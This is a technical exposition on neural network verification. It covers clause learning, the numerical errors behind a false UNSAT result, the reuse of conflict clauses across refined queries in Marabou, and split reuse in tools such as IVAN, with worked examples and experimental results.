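The comparison with proof-producing Marabou is still a sensible test of clause learning, because both tools lack the same features. It shows that learning from conflicts can greatly speed up a verifier with relatively weak bounds. The gain could be smaller once Picid supports DeepPoly, because stronger bounds close many branches earlier and may leave fewer conflicts to learn from. Clause learning and stronger bounds could also reinforce each other, because stronger bounds might yield contradictions that depend on fewer phases.

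### Numerical errors

Picid gave one wrong UNSAT answer in the 2026 experiments, which Isac and colleagues traced to numerical instability. This is the most serious mistake a verifier can make, because it reports a property as proved when a violation exists. The query came from CERSYVE, a benchmark of networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems. These networks are small, with 65 to 198 ReLUs in the set used for the proof-minimization study, so network size alone doesn't explain the error.

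Marabou's simplex solver uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. A Farkas proof depends on whether a sum is negative, so a small rounding error can make the proof fail when the sum's true maximum is close to 0. In 2022, Isac and colleagues checked proofs for more than 1.46 million leaves from 113 UNSAT queries on ACAS Xu. The proofs failed for 77 leaves across 16 queries. They then passed these leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed that all 77 were infeasible, taking under 20 seconds for each, so the UNSAT answers were correct.

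Clause learning could make such errors more harmful. In a plain tree search, a false contradiction closes only one branch. If the verifier learns a clause from it, that clause can also close other branches, including one that contains a real violation. Shortening the clause puts more branches at risk. To rule this out, a proof checker would have to check the learned clauses and the SAT solver's reasoning as well as the contradictions in the arithmetic.

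### Availability in Marabou

Marabou's 2024 release already contained much of the groundwork for clause learning, but clause learning itself doesn't appear to have reached the main release by July 2026. Isac, a lead author of the Picid paper, gave a tutorial on Marabou that month and demonstrated options for Split-and-Conquer, branching rules and proof production, but none for CDCL. This is only indirect evidence, because the tutorial doesn't cover every option.

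## Reusing conflicts across related queries

The clause-learning verifiers described so far use their clauses to answer a single query, but many tasks consist of a series of similar queries on one network. For example, to find out how much noise an image classifier tolerates, a user runs the same query at several noise levels. In March 2026, Elsaleh and colleagues extended Marabou so that a query can start with the conflict clauses from earlier ones. A learned splitting policy also draws on earlier queries, but only to predict which splits will work well. A conflict clause has been proven for the query that produced it, so if it also holds for the new query, the verifier can use it to skip part of the search.

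### When a clause stays valid

Elsaleh and colleagues call one query a refinement of another if it meets three conditions:

- Both queries are about the same network.
- The first allows no inputs that the second rules out.
- The first counts no output as a violation unless the second does too.

A refined query uses the same network with equal or stricter constraints, so every conflict clause from the original query remains valid. Suppose a clause forbids some combination of neuron phases, but an input satisfies the refined query with those phases. The original query also allows that input and treats its output as a violation. Because the network is the same, the input produces the same phases in the original query, which contradicts the clause.

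In the small network, the query y ≤ −0.5 gives the clause "n1 is active", because y can't be negative when n1 is inactive. The query y ≤ −1 is a refinement, so the clause still holds and the verifier can skip the split on n1. The query y ≤ 0.1 is not a refinement, because it accepts more outputs. The clause fails for this query because the input (−0.5, 0) makes both ReLUs inactive and gives y = 0, which satisfies the query.

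Inheriting the clause anyway could produce a wrong answer. Suppose the new query is y ≤ 0.1 with x1 between −1 and −0.5. Every such input makes n1 inactive and gives y = 0, so the query is SAT. A verifier that inherited the clause "n1 is active" would return UNSAT.

A clause learned from one query is guaranteed to remain valid for any refinement of that query, but it may also hold for queries that aren't refinements. For example, "n1 is active" holds for both y ≤ −0.5 and y ≤ −0.1, although the second query doesn't refine the first. The verifier would have to prove the clause again to find this out, whereas it can check refinement by comparing the two sets of constraints.

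The definition also implies that if a query is UNSAT, all its refinements are UNSAT too, so there is no need to search them. Inherited conflicts can therefore save work only if the earlier query returned SAT or timed out.

### The incremental conflict analyser

The component that stores and applies the clauses is called the incremental conflict analyser. It works alongside Marabou's ordinary search:

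1. The procedure that issues the queries gives each one an identifier and a list of earlier queries whose conflicts it may inherit.
2. The analyser loads all the clauses from those queries into a fresh copy of the SAT solver CaDiCaL.
3. At each search state, Marabou tightens bounds as usual. If it finds a violation, it returns SAT. If it finds that the state is infeasible, it records a conflict and closes the branch.
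4. If neither happens, the analyser passes all the phases fixed so far to CaDiCaL. If they contradict the clauses, Marabou closes the branch. If the clauses force other ReLUs into particular phases, Marabou adds those phases as new bounds.
5. Marabou chooses a split by its existing rule and continues.

Step 4 never removes a real violation, because a real violation satisfies every valid clause. Before storing a new conflict, the analyser checks whether a shorter or equal one from the same query already covers it.

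This changes Marabou much less than Picid does. CaDiCaL doesn't run the search, and the clauses aren't used to choose splits. Elsaleh and colleagues suggest splitting first on neurons that often appear in conflicts, as Picid does with VSIDS, but leave this to future work.

### Why whole decision trails are useful here

The recorded conflicts appear to be whole decision trails. Elsaleh and colleagues build each clause from every decision on an infeasible trail, and neither the paper nor its appendices describe a step that shortens the clause. They acknowledge that a conflict may include phases that aren't needed for the contradiction, and leave finding minimal conflicts to future work. Picid's proofs could supply shorter clauses, which would be just as safe to inherit.

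A clause that negates a whole trail prunes nothing new in the search tree that produced it, but it can prune the tree of a later query. This is partly because a refined query often has narrower input ranges, so bound tightening fixes more phases. CaDiCaL checks the clauses against these phases as well as those Marabou chose by splitting.

For example, suppose Marabou runs the query y ≤ −0.5 on the small network, splits on n2 first, and closes the branch where both ReLUs are inactive. The whole trail gives the clause "n1 is active, or n2 is active". A later query keeps y ≤ −0.5 but restricts x1 to [−1, 0.5] and x2 to [0.5, 1]. Since x1 − x2 is then never positive, bound tightening makes n2 inactive, and the clause forces n1 to be active, which settles both phases without a split. Without the clause, the relaxation would still allow the false solution x1 = −0.25, x2 = 0.5, n1 = 0.5, n2 = 0,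 and Marabou might have to split on n1.

Whole trails are also useful in combination. Suppose an earlier query made ReLU *a* active, split on ReLU *b*, and closed both branches before finding a violation with *a* inactive. It recorded two clauses:

- *a* is inactive, or *b* is inactive.
- *a* is inactive, or *b* is active.

If a later query makes *a* active, no phase of *b* satisfies both clauses, so CaDiCaL can close the branch immediately. The same happens with larger subtrees. If the earlier search closed 500 leaves below some state, their 500 clauses together rule out that state, and the later search doesn't have to visit the leaves again.

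### Three experiments

Elsaleh and colleagues compared Marabou with and without conflict reuse on three tasks. Each task is a series of queries, such as all those needed to find one image's robustness radius. The last two columns give averages per task. A propagation is any time inherited clauses closed a branch or fixed a phase.

| Task | Cases compared | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts | Propagations |
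|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 1,000 images | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting | 491 of 680 queries | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Sufficient features | 70 of 1,000 images | 848.52 features | 844.21 features | 92.14 | 2.30 |

The robustness radius of an image is the smallest change to its pixels that can alter the network's answer. The goal of the experiment was to find this radius to within 0.001 for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. Reusing conflicts made the search 1.35 times faster on average and solved 25 more images, but 815 of the 1,000 images remained unsolved.

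The procedure is a binary search between a radius at which the network is robust and a larger one at which it isn't. Each query tests the radius halfway between them. UNSAT raises the lower limit to that radius, and SAT reduces the upper limit to it. A query can inherit conflicts only from queries with larger radii, whose allowed inputs include all of its own. Reusing conflicts from a smaller radius would be unsafe, because the added inputs might produce a combination of phases that was impossible before.

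Suppose the search starts with limits of 0 and 0.08. It tests 0.04 and gets SAT, with a violation exactly that far from the image. It then tests 0.02, reusing the conflicts from the 0.04 query. If the result is UNSAT, the next radius is 0.03, where the search can reuse conflicts from 0.04 but not from 0.02. Every later radius will be larger than 0.02, so the conflicts from the UNSAT query are never used again. This discards many conflicts, because an UNSAT query has to close every branch, while a SAT query may stop after closing only a few.

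After a timeout, the next query can't always reuse earlier conflicts. If the query at 0.04 times out, neither limit changes, and the search tries 0.02, which inherits any conflicts learned at 0.04. If that query also times out, the search tries 0.06, which can't inherit conflicts from either.

**Input splitting.** The second experiment used queries from a spacecraft-docking problem. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes the task, in which a neural network steers one spacecraft towards another and must obey a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. A second network learns a certificate, which is a function that proves the controller reaches its goal safely if certain conditions hold. A verifier looks for states where these conditions fail, and training continues with those states added.

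Elsaleh and colleagues collected 680 queries from one such training run. Marabou ran each query for up to five seconds. If a query timed out, Marabou halved its widest input range and tried each half with a limit 1.5 times as long, up to 1,200 seconds in total. Unlike in Split-and-Conquer, each half inherits the conflicts from all the timed-out queries it was split from. The two halves can't share conflicts, because neither contains the other.

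The speedup of 1.92 excludes 189 queries that needed no splitting, since there were no conflicts to inherit. Each of those queries took at most five seconds, so including them would lower the speedup only to about 1.88, assuming that recording conflicts didn't slow them down.

**Sufficient features.** The third experiment searched for sets of input features that explain a traffic-sign classifier's answers. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their actual values guarantees the same answer, whatever values the other features take. The procedure starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them in groups. If a query is UNSAT, the whole group stays free and the procedure moves on to different features, so the next query usually isn't a refinement of the previous one. If the query returns SAT or times out, the procedure divides the group and tries again with fewer free features,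 which makes the new query a refinement.

Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could reuse, and the comparison covers just those 70. Their explanations became 0.5% smaller on average. If the explanations for the other 930 didn't change, the average reduction over all 1,000 images is about 0.3 features.

The benefit of reuse is easier to see while the search is still running. For about the first 20 seconds, Marabou performed similarly with and without reuse, and was sometimes slightly ahead without it because it didn't have to record conflicts. After that, the version with reuse usually had the smaller explanation. Reuse could therefore help someone who plans to stop the search early, but only on the minority of images where conflicts arise.

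### What explains the gains

Elsaleh and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on how often one query refines another. This fits the design of the three tasks. With input splitting, every query after the first inherits conflicts from all its ancestors, and these are still useful because the ancestors all timed out. The radius search inherits conflicts only when it moves to a smaller radius, and the feature search only after it fails to free a group. But the tasks also use different networks and time limits, and the third is evaluated on explanation size instead of time. A cleaner test would vary the amount of inheritance within one task.

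Propagations were surprisingly rare, with about 8 for every 107 recorded conflicts on the radius task and about 2 for every 92 on the feature task. Some conflicts could not help because they came from UNSAT queries or from the last query in a series. Others may have been too long to apply, in which case shortening the clauses would be worth the effort.

A few propagations can still save a lot of time, because closing a branch near the root counts as one propagation even if thousands of search states lie below it. The results don't include the number of search states, so it is unclear whether this happened.

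There is another possible source of the speedup. Elsaleh and colleagues also gave Marabou a way to keep the encoded network between queries and change only the constraints on its inputs and outputs. They don't say whether the baseline used this feature. If it didn't, some of the time saved came from avoiding repeated setup. That matters most for input splitting, where an average of 1.7 propagations accompanied a halving of the running time. (The text gives the same average per verification attempt, so the number per task may be higher.)

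### Reusing splits when the network changes

A verifier can't safely reuse conflict clauses after the network's weights change. If the small network's output became y = −n1 + n2 − 0.6, an input with both ReLUs inactive would give y = −0.6. That would satisfy the query y ≤ −0.5 with n1 inactive, so the clause "n1 is active" would no longer hold. In the docking problem, each round of training changes the certificate, so the verifier can't safely carry conflicts from one round to the next.

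Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, verify changed networks with a tool called IVAN. It reuses the splits from the earlier proof but proves every leaf again. This is safe because the leaves of a search tree cover all cases whatever the weights are. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds last time and prioritises those that worked well. In a small example, verifying the changed network from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Starting from the old leaves takes five, and removing a poor split first reduces this to three.

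Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights had been rounded to save memory. The average speedup was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu. The largest speedup was 43 times, on a query whose solving time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy queries became slightly slower, and rounding the weights more coarsely usually reduced the speedup. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) continues this work on verifying changed networks.

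Reusing splits can also help on a fixed network when the new query isn't a refinement. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tried a simplified version of IVAN's method on explanation queries, some of which free more features than the query before. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, it reduced the average time from 477 to 275 seconds. On networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs, it made almost no difference. De Palma et al. think that with so many ReLUs, a split that helps one query is unlikely to help the next.

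Another disadvantage of reusing old splits is that a verifier that starts from the leaves of an earlier tree has to process all of them, even if the splits were poor. When De Palma and colleagues test features one at a time, they discard the leaves after a timeout because reusing them would probably cause another. By contrast, an inherited conflict clause leaves Marabou free to choose new splits, so a timed-out query can still be a good source of conflicts.

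Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, reused search trees and cutting planes in a general-purpose optimiser. Reuse cut the average time by 89% to 97%, depending on the network, when they moved from one UNSAT query to another with a larger radius. Conflict clauses can't be inherited from a smaller radius to a larger one. Between SAT queries, however, reuse raised the average time from 142 seconds to 731. Current verifiers are much more specialised than this optimiser and may have less repeated work to save.
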